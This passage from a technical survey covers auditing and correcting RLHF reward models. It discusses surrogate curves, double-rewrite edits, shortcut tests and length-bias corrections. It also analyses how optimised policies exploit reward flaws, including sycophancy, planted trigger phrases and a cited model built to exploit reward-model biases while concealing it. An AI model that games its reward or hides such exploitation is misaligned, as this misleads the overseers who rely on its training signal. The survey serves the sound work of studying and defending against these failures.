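The average can also hide an interaction with the type of prompt, so the auditor should compute it separately for each type. The auditor can also reverse the edit. An additive surrogate predicts that shortening a 600-word answer to 300 words lowers the score by as much as the opposite edit raises it. If the two effects clearly differ in size, either the reward isn't additive or the edits changed different things.

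"Keep the content the same" also needs a definition. An editor can lengthen an answer by repeating its points or by adding detail, and a reward model may score the two differently. Repetition is the more revealing edit for an audit of policy training, because a policy can produce it very easily.

### Rewriting twice

Editing hundreds of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it, but language models tend to change more than they should. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever edit it was asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore rewrite each response twice, first to switch the feature and then to switch it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

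One test of the method used film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. Some words were deliberately misspelt, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

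To see when this works, write the score as g(W, Z) + h(E). W is the feature under test (1 if present, 0 if absent), Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and E is whatever it changes by accident. For a response that originally has the feature,

second rewrite − first rewrite = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(E₂) − h(E₁).

The last two terms cancel on average if the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The formula also assumes that these changes don't interact with anything else in the response. This is a much weaker assumption than the additive surrogate's, because W and Z can still interact.

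As Reber and colleagues misspelt more words, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference between the two groups' average scores both moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Rewriting twice does not remove side effects that depend on the direction of the edit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the method to create pairs for five features, including length. In its example of a length edit, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. If lengthening adds such details and shortening removes them, the estimated effect of length includes the effects of detail and technical vocabulary.

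In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge that other properties can change along with the edited one. When they train reward models, they pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie. An auditor could similarly score both versions of the exercise answer under a question about tax law. The extra facts don't help answer that question, so any remaining difference in score probably comes from length or style.

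### Edits that reverse a choice

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, test whether editing one of two responses changes which one the reward model prefers. They use 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words, then makes the preferred response worse or the other one better in that respect. The share of edits that reverse the reward model's preference measures its sensitivity to the attribute.

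The method found at least one reversing edit for each of the two responses in 80% of comparisons about helpfulness and 69% of those about harmlessness. With random edits by GPT-4o, the rates were 21% and 22%. On a third dataset, with responses of about 800 words, the rate was 33% for the method and 4% for random edits.

Only one of the three reward models in the study was trained on the harmlessness data, and it was especially sensitive to harmfulness on that data. This agrees with the regression in *SEAL*, which apparently compared the same model with its predecessor. The score also went up when GPT-4o edited a refusal to help with betting on dog fights to make it disrespectful to the user, an effect few auditors would have thought to check for. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two larger reward models.

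Reversal rates are hard to compare with a curve because they depend on how close the two responses' scores were before the change. A one-point change reverses a choice when the gap is half a point but not when it is two points. The auditor should therefore use the change in score to check a curve.

### From candidate to confirmed shortcut

A model may not rely on a pattern even if the pattern is very strongly associated with a label in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows this for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short program. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits each remaining pattern out of individual texts, the program confirms that it is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. A pattern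 counts as a shortcut if removing it makes the classifier significantly less confident in the associated label.

They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical test, the edits confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it.

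In film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 word patterns that could be tested. The edits had to preserve the meaning, so they presumably replaced one word of praise with another. Since a null result applies only to what the edit changed, this one doesn't show that the classifier ignores sentiment.

When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the statistical stage on RewardBench 2, where apologetic refusals were very strongly associated with one side of the safety comparisons. They did not test any reward model with edits, so these results describe only the benchmark. An auditor fits an additive surrogate to the reward model's own scores, so its curves show how features are associated with those scores, but the auditor still needs edits to check whether the model responds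 to the features themselves.

*RewardExplainer* runs its add-and-remove tests on reward models. A proposed property passes only if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Requiring both results guards against score changes caused by rewriting itself. If every rewrite raised the score by fixing typos, any property would pass the first test, but it would pass the second only if removing it lowered the score by more than the typo fixes raised it.

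For one reward model, training the explainer on the test results raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o without this training reached 36%, and the attributes of Jiang and colleagues reached 21%. If only the direction of the change counts, a property with no effect would pass both tests about a quarter of the time by chance, so 21% isn't evidence that those attributes explain anything. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Jiang and colleagues, because GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair, while their method tests all 15.

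The explainer also proposed features that an auditor could add to a surrogate. One was a precise but unsupported statement of confidence, such as "roughly 80–90%", which can make an answer look more credible.

### The size of the length effect

Length seems to have a real effect on scores in many reward models, but a smaller one than correlations suggest. Reber and colleagues compared their estimates with simple differences in average score for several leading reward models, and the simple differences gave much larger effects for length. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, but this goes too far as a general conclusion. Fein and colleagues also edited responses and found a length effect in all five of their reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues, using double rewrites, found that models preferred the wordier version in 60% of pairs, compared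 with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tested length on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 474,000 longer or shorter versions of responses from 50,000 pairs, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition without changing the meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its new versions reversed the reward model's choice, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). But they had selected only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the figure does not apply to preference data in general.

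Retraining a reward model on edited pairs raised its accuracy from 25% to 49% on pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter response. This removed a strong preference for length, but 49% is about chance. The average on the first version of RewardBench was also close to 50% before and after retraining. Even so, a policy trained on the new reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter and beat a reference model 33% of the time, up from 28%.

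### Planted biases

These tests don't show whether an audit would find a bias that is definitely there. To check that, the auditor needs a reward model with a known flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did something similar for policies in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. To test auditing methods, they released a language model that exploits reward-model biases and conceals that it does so.

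In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in reward models to test CausalRM, a training method meant to keep irrelevant features out of the part of the network that determines the reward. They trained the models on HH-RLHF after adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so it carried no information about quality. An ordinary reward model ranked 59.2% of these test pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. With CausalRM, accuracy fell only from 72.3% without the phrase to 70.6% with it.

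The evidence on length is weaker. It comes from comparing average scores across answers of different lengths, but those answers were to different mathematical problems, and the longer ones may belong to harder problems.

Suppose Yang and colleagues added the planted phrase to each response independently, and only response A has it. The probability of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 if people chose A and 0.2 × 0.2 if they chose B, so the phrase multiplies the odds in favour of A by 16, whatever else the two responses contain. If both responses have the phrase, or neither does, the odds don't change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal reward for the planted data is therefore the original ideal reward plus log 16, or about 2.8 points, for responses with the phrase. The phrase's contribution is exactly additive, even if the rest of the reward is not.

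Nobody appears to have used such a plant to test an additive surrogate. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Train one reward model on the planted data and a control on the original data.
2. Add the phrase to new responses and rescore them with both models. No rewriting is necessary, so the average change is each model's true response to the phrase. For the planted model it may differ from 2.8, because training is imperfect.
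3. Fit a surrogate to each model's scores, with the phrase on the feature list, and compare its estimate with the true response.
4. Take the phrase off the list and refit. Check which other curves change, and whether the pairs with the largest errors lead the auditor to the phrase.
5. Repeat with weaker plants. Adding the phrase to 60% of chosen and 40% of rejected responses, for example, gives an ideal bonus of only 0.8 points.

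The audit responses should contain the phrase more often when they are long or polite. If the phrase were independent of every other feature, the test would be too easy, because even a simple difference in averages would recover the phrase's effect.

A phrase is either present or absent, so it cannot test the shape of a curve. The auditor could instead plant a graded feature, such as the number of emojis at the end of a response. The ideal contribution of each number is the logarithm of its share among chosen responses divided by its share among rejected ones:

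| Emojis added | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ideal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | −1.39 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 35% | 20% | 0.56 |

If the reward model has learned this pattern, a good surrogate's curve should rise up to two emojis and then level off.

### Human judgements of the same edits

Editing a response can confirm that a reward model responds to a feature, but it doesn't show whether people want it to. Kim and colleagues largely skip this question. When shortening a winning response reverses the reward model's choice, they label the other response as better and train on that label, without asking a person to compare the new pair.

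For each of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 edited pairs and took the majority choice. They compared these choices with those of four reward models and three language models used as judges.

The reward models chose the version with a list in about 90% of pairs, but people mostly preferred the list too, and the models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed in more than half of the pairs. The evidence of bias is therefore much stronger for jargon and vagueness than for lists.

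The reward models scored the flattering version higher about as often as people chose it, but the models' rankings differed from people's choices on roughly 40% of individual pairs. An auditor who compared only the overall rates would have missed these differences.

With 100 pairs per feature, each of these rates could be off by about ten percentage points. The rates also depend on the judges. For jargon, the judges were online workers in the United States and Britain, and a specialist might prefer the technical vocabulary the workers disliked.

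Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models to disfavour each feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training had weakened a preference that people shared.

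## Can a suspect component be subtracted from the reward?

If an audit finds that a reward model gives too much credit for length, developers could subtract the length curve from the score and train the policy on the remainder. This requires no new labels and no retraining of the reward model. Published versions deal mostly with length. Their main difficulty is that a length curve can also include credit for qualities people want.

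### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the score as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, A) = q(x, A) + b(length of A).

To estimate b, they use LOWESS, a refined running-line smoother, to smooth the scores of many responses against length in characters. At each length, LOWESS fits a line to the nearest responses, for example the nearest third of the data, and gives more weight to the closest ones. It then repeats the fits a few times, giving less weight to responses whose scores lie far from the curve.

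They then subtract the curve from every score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The first update of backfitting fits the marginal curve, because all the other curves are still zero. Calibration stops there and subtracts that curve from the reward. In the length-and-lists example, where the score is 1.0 L + 0.5 K, it subtracts 1.3 L and leaves −0.3 L + 0.5 K. The corrected score has no correlation with length. But if two answers use lists equally, the longer one now gets a lower score, whereas the original score favored it.

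The method is sound if average true quality is the same at every response length, as Huang and colleagues assume. If average quality varies with length as some function m, the smoother estimates b + m, and the subtraction removes real quality differences along with the bias b.

### Results

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which averages accuracy over four categories of response pairs. Calibration raised the benchmark score by 2.93 points on average, or by 3.11 points when they first subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character from the reward. Four or five models got worse, depending on the version, but by about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

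The same method reduced a bias towards Markdown formatting and gained 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the two features are correlated. For the joint correction, they smoothed the score over both features at once instead of fitting a separate curve for each.

They also used calibrated scores to train policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer the policy's answers to a baseline's if length did not affect its choice. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, calibration raised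 the win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and shortened the answers by 15% to 24%. A fixed penalty achieved most of this gain. In one combination, the win rate was 41.0% with the original reward, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with calibration.

### Quality and length

RewardBench violates the assumption that quality is independent of length. Always picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time, and about 90% of the time in the hardest chat category. Huang and colleagues got their best average result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated curve, which makes the score favour shorter answers. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from how the benchmark's pairs were chosen.

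In ordinary preference data, the relationship is reversed. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets.

Sometimes nearly all of the length trend is legitimate. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined a critic, a model trained to score how likely an answer is to be correct. The critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, and accuracy fell almost identically, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the marginal curve would raise the scores of the longest answers by 0.75 relative to the shortest, although few of the longest answers are correct.

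A length bias remained when correctness was held fixed. Among correct answers, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased, even before the limit. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. *Unlocking the Critic* counts only this remaining trend as bias. In an additive audit, the trend is the partial curve for length when correctness is included as a feature.

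The independence assumption is more reasonable on RM-Bench, a test in which a language model rewrites correct and incorrect answers in the same three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores on this test still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. Correctness can't explain much of that correlation, though differences between prompts might.

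### Pooled and within-prompt curves

Huang and colleagues fit one curve to responses from all prompts, so the curve also reflects score differences between prompts. Suppose the answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and both score 5, while the answers to a hard question have 300 and 400 words and both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either question. But a straight line fitted to all four answers falls by 0.8 points per 100 words, and subtracting it creates a length bias that puts the longer answer to each question 0.8 points ahead.

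Fein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used five reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average strength within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, the within-prompt average rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and all five reward models favoured longer answers to the same question after calibration. Lamparth and colleagues, who report the same correlations, did not tune the smoother for each reward model, so better settings might have helped somewhat.

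A pooled curve can slope the wrong way. One of the five models, AllenAI-Llama-8B, gave longer responses higher scores overall on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Yet on mathematics problems, it preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, and only 56% of the time when that answer was rewritten to be wordy. This model penalises wordiness, at least in mathematics, and subtracting a rising curve would increase the penalty. On AlpacaEval, calibration moved its within-prompt correlation between length and score further from zero, from −0.061 to −0.099.

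Fitting the curve to score differences between responses to the same prompt would avoid this error. It would not separate the effect of length from the effects of correctness or lists, which also vary between those responses.

### Fixed penalties and separate heads

The simplest correction subtracts a constant times the length. This treats the effect of length as a straight line whose slope the developer chooses instead of estimating, so it doesn't adjust for the reward model's scale or the direction of its bias. On RewardBench 2, the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses is 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A penalty of one point per 1,000 characters is about a tenth of the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B but more than a third for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which already penalises wordy answers.

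Huang and colleagues saw the effect of scale when they measured how much a language model could change its win rate just by writing longer or shorter responses. With a fixed penalty, this sensitivity was 37.8% for one reward model and 13.6% for another. Calibration lowered these figures to 11.8% and 9.0%.

*ODIN* (2024) instead separates length from quality during training. It gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, and trains both on the same human comparisons. An extra term in the training loss pushes the length signal into one head and quality into the other. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head.

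Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use a similar design, with this term in the loss:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length).

Minimising it drives the quality score's correlation with length towards zero. In the length-and-lists example, the quality head could meet this condition by learning −0.3 L + 0.5 K, the same remainder that calibration leaves. Zero correlation also rules out only a linear trend. A quality score that rises up to 300 words and falls afterwards could have no correlation with length and still depend on it strongly.

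Bu and colleagues argue that length legitimately matters for some prompts, such as requests for a detailed explanation, and that uniform corrections remove too much. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, an ordinary reward model agreed with people 62.2% of the time, and one trained with *ODIN* agreed 57.9% of the time. The *ODIN* model had a higher error rate than the ordinary model on pairs classed as length-sensitive (45% versus 19%) and a lower one on length-neutral pairs (39% versus 64%).

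Their alternative keeps the length head and lets the prompt set its weight:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score.

This raised agreement to 63.2%, slightly above the ordinary model. Policies trained on it beat those trained on the ordinary reward 37% of the time, lost 28% and tied the rest. With *ODIN*, the policies won 28% and lost 31%. The weight w plays the same role as the query weights in Zhuang and colleagues' search rankings. However, Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the chosen response was the longer one, so the error rates by category describe people's choices more than the kinds of prompt.

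### FiMi-RM

FiMi-RM, from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a neural additive model with one feature. Zhao, Cai and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place. They then train a small network to predict the reward from only the response's length, encoded as 32 sine and cosine values. This network has about 6,400 weights, which makes it almost the same size as one feature network in Agarwal and colleagues' smaller design.

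For a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF, the curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. It is a marginal curve, because it was fitted without any other features. It also has no units, because training maximises the strength of the correlation between predicted and actual reward, which doesn't change if the curve is stretched or flipped upside down. An auditor would have to rescale the curve to express it in reward points. An earlier version of the method (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also minimised the squared error, which fixes the scale.

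Zhao and colleagues continue training the reward model on human comparisons, with an added penalty on the correlation between its scores and the curve, rather than subtracting the curve. Training switches between the reward model and the small network every eight steps, so the curve can adjust to the remaining length bias.

The table compares reward models on held-out comparisons and in two uses, choosing the best of eight responses and labelling pairs for DPO.

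| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen response longer | Accuracy, rejected response longer | Accuracy, all pairs | Length-controlled win rate, best of 8 | Length-controlled win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 58.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 62.2 |

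FiMi-RM reduced the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8, with almost no loss in overall accuracy. After DPO, the policy trained with FiMi-RM gave answers averaging 757 characters, compared with 1,089 for the ordinary reward model. ODIN barely changed accuracy here but reduced it greatly on WebGPT, so how much a method overcorrects seems to depend on the data and settings.

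It is less certain that a curve improves on a straight line. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the best-of-8 win rate fell by less than a point, to 71.7%. A plain multilayer network reached 71.4% and a polynomial only 67.1%, so the type of flexible curve mattered more than whether they used a flexible curve or a straight line. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether human preferences are independent of length.

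### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues' method, mechanistic reward shaping, works on the reward model's internal state instead of a word count. They collect pairs of long and short correct answers to the same questions and average the final internal state h over each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. To correct a response, they remove the part of its internal state that lies along p:

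h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the internal state, w·h, removing the direction p from h subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. Here p·h is the model's internal measure of length or wordiness, and w·p is the weight the reward gives it. The correction is still a subtraction, but it needs no assumption about how the reward varies with the number of words. Because p comes from answers to the same questions, differences between prompts largely cancel.

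In the best-of-64 tests, the method reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.103 to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. The accuracy of the selected mathematics answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but essentially all of the gain came from one older reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues sort biases by whether this kind of linear correction removes them. They class length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list as low-complexity biases, although the correction only partly removed the position bias. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, and the correction reduced that drop to about zero.

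To check whether a bias lies mostly along one direction, they trained a classifier to recognise it from the reward model's internal state, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, which is close to chance. In a smaller reward model it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model also encodes length in other directions.

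Sycophancy and a preference for the styles of particular language models are the high-complexity biases. On one benchmark, removing an "agreement" direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced how often it sided with a user's wrong answer from 37% to 16%. But when the reward model would have been wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 17% of the time, down from 57%. A reward model should reward agreement only when the user is right, so agreement should affect the reward through an interaction with correctness. Subtracting a single curve for agreement would probably fail for the same reason.

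### Overshooting

Wang, Donoway and Murfet corrected a reward model by changing the weight of each training pair and retraining. They estimated each pair's susceptibility, which measures how giving the pair more weight would change the model's losses on different parts of RM-Bench. In the Easy part, the correct answer has the longer or more elaborate style. In the Hard part, the incorrect answer does, and in the Normal part the styles match. They chose weights expected to improve the model's results on Hard and make its results on Easy somewhat worse.

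For comparison, they computed weights from length alone, giving pairs less weight when people had chosen the longer response and more when people had chosen the shorter one. The table gives accuracy from single training runs.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Based on susceptibilities | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
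| Based on length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points, but they also reversed the model's style bias. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard. This one does much worse on Easy, so it now favours plain answers over elaborate ones. A developer who looked only at the Hard column would miss this and prefer the length-only weights. Accuracy on Normal hardly changed, which suggests that the model still scores correct answers higher when style doesn't interfere.

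Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not tune the length-only weights to work as a correction. They set the strength to match that of the susceptibility weights, and they say a gentler version might do better. Their experiment also changed the training data instead of subtracting anything from a score. But subtracting too steep a length curve would cause the same reversal, which would look like an improvement on a test made up only of hard cases.

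The susceptibility weights also reduced accuracy on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96% to 52% on average over five runs. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a longer answer. The correction had reduced the weight of these pairs or reversed their labels. Restoring their weights raised accuracy to 83%. Subtracting a length curve could similarly favour short refusals over full answers, so an auditor should check refusals separately.

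### Which curve to subtract

If people value lists but don't care about length itself, the right correction in the length-and-lists example is to subtract the partial curve, 1.0 L, which leaves exactly 0.5 K. This remainder still has a correlation of 0.6 with length because longer answers contain more lists, so zero correlation is the wrong test here. A better test is to lengthen answers without adding lists and check that the corrected score stays the same.

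The marginal curve is the better choice when the features that accompany length are also unwanted and the auditor cannot measure them. If K stood for unmeasured padding, the whole score in the example would be bias. Subtracting the partial curve would leave a variance of 0.25, while subtracting the marginal curve would leave 0.16. After the marginal subtraction, a policy that wrote longer answers with the usual amount of padding for their length would gain nothing on average. If the auditor could measure the padding, subtracting both partial curves would remove the bias completely.

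If people value some extra length, the auditor should subtract only the reward for length that exceeds their preference. In the earlier comparison with human choices, the reward model's curve rose by 0.4 between 300 and 600 words and the human curve by 0.1. Subtracting the difference between the curves would remove 0.3 and keep the 0.1 that annotators supported. This assumes the two curves are on the same scale and the developers accept the annotators' judgement.

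Developers should subtract neither curve if editing length alone doesn't change the score, since the curve then describes something other than the effect of length. They also shouldn't subtract either one if length and another feature are so closely correlated that the data can't separate their effects, or if the effect of length changes direction between prompts. In the example with equal numbers of essay and factual prompts, the length curve is flat, so subtracting it would do nothing. A prompt-dependent weight like Bu and colleagues' could correct for length in that case. Even after a well-chosen subtraction, a policy trained on the reward may exploit other features instead.

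## Do the curves predict what a policy will exploit?

Fitted curves can predict which features will shift early in training, provided the audit used responses from the policy that developers are about to train. The marginal curve is the right one to use because correlated features shift together. Under strong optimisation, the prediction can be badly wrong, even about whether a feature will increase or decrease.

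### The optimised policy

Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. Write π₀(A | x) for the probability that the starting policy gives response A to prompt x, and π for the policy in training. For each prompt, the objective is

average of r(x, A) under π − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here β is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to the β in the over-optimisation formulas. The policy that maximises this objective is

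π*(A | x) = π₀(A | x) × e^(r(x, A)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses are equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely with β = 0.5.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the formula by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The policy π affects only the KL term, which is zero only when π equals π*. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

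Real training only approximates π* and often stops well before reaching it. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

### Drift and covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to calculate how training shifts the average of any feature g. For a given prompt,

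average of g under π* − average of g under π₀ = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

Both the covariance and Z refer to the starting policy's responses. If β is large compared with the spread of the scores, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. The shift is then approximately

Cov(g, r) / β.

Light optimisation therefore shifts each feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward. That covariance depends only on the distribution of g and the average score at each value of g, which is the marginal curve. If g has a standard deviation of 1 and its marginal curve is a straight line, the shift is the slope divided by β. The partial curve describes how the reward model relies on the feature, subject to the limits described earlier, but it does not give the shift. Since the formula applies to each prompt separately, the auditor has to compute the covariance within each prompt and then average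 across prompts.

If a fraction p of the starting policy's responses have a yes-or-no feature, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between responses with and without it. So if the starting policy rarely agrees with users' false beliefs, light optimisation will make it do so only slightly more often.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on agreement with false beliefs. They report that the reward gap between agreeing and corrective responses predicted which way the policy's behaviour drifted, and that such gaps caused drift in every configuration they considered. This is good evidence for one yes-or-no feature, but no published study appears to have fitted curves for a list of features and compared them with how a policy trained on the same reward later behaved.

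### Length and lists under optimisation

In the length-and-lists example, the score is 1.0 L + 0.5 K and the features have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose they are also normally distributed among the starting policy's responses to every prompt, and β = 1. The covariance formula is then exact, and the shifts, in standard deviations, are

- length: 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3
- lists: 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.1.

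These are the two marginal slopes. The same calculation gives the shifts after developers subtract a length term from the reward:

| Reward used in training | Shift in length | Shift in lists |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.0 L + 0.5 K | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Partial length term removed, 0.5 K | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Marginal length term removed, −0.3 L + 0.5 K | 0 | 0.32 |

This example shows that a policy can write longer answers even when its reward does not depend on length. With the reward 0.5 K, the policy favours responses with more lists, which also tend to be longer. The example is only an illustration, since real features are not normally distributed and real rewards are not exactly linear.

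Removing the marginal term keeps the average length unchanged. Shapira and colleagues derive this kind of correction for sycophancy. They consider all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy, and show that subtracting a penalty on agreement from the reward produces the one closest to the ordinary optimised policy. Applied to length in the example, their approach would subtract 1.3 L from the reward.

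The table also doesn't show the effect of scale. Suppose true quality is 0.5 K, so people value lists and don't care about length. Training on the original reward raises average quality by 0.55, while training on the corrected reward, 0.5 K, raises it by only 0.25, even though the corrected reward measures quality perfectly. The correction reduces the reward's standard deviation from 1.36 to 0.5, so the same penalty holds the policy closer to its starting point. If developers multiply the corrected reward by 2.72 to restore the original spread, quality rises by 0.68, with the same KL divergence as for the original reward. A developer who compared the two policies without rescaling would wrongly conclude that the correction had reduced quality.

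### Strong optimisation

The covariance formula fails under strong optimisation partly because e^(r/β) gives so much weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a feature with a lower average score can still become more common if some responses that have it score extremely high. Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The other responses' scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Flattery falls to 9.7% of responses with β = 10 but rises to 23% with β = 1. A marginal curve contains only the averages, so it would predict a fall in both cases.

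Rare features cause a similar error. Take the phrase from the discussion of fidelity, which appears in one response in a thousand and adds three typical gaps to the score, and suppose it is unrelated to everything else that affects the score. With β measured in typical gaps, its share after optimisation would be:

| β | Share predicted by the covariance | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2% |
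| 0.5 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 99% |

An auditor who had the phrase on the list and knew its effect could calculate the last column exactly.

Optimisation can also move responses out of the range where the auditor fitted the curves. In the length-and-lists example with β = 0.25, optimisation makes the average response 5.2 standard deviations longer. Only about one in ten million of the starting policy's responses is that long, so an audit of 100,000 would almost certainly contain none. Beyond the data, a cubic smoothing spline continues as a straight line, while an explainable boosting machine stays at the height of its last step. The two surrogates would give different predictions about whether even longer responses score higher, and the auditor could not tell from the audited responses which was right.

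New combinations of features, such as long answers without lists, cause the same problem within the range of each single feature.

The KL penalty does not reliably prevent such extremes. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, it fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, which means that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the starting policy gives a response that scores 1,000 points too high once in a billion times. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, for a KL divergence of only about 0.15. By comparison, the optimised policy in the length-and-lists example, with β = 1, has a divergence of 0.93.

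### Estimating the shift without training

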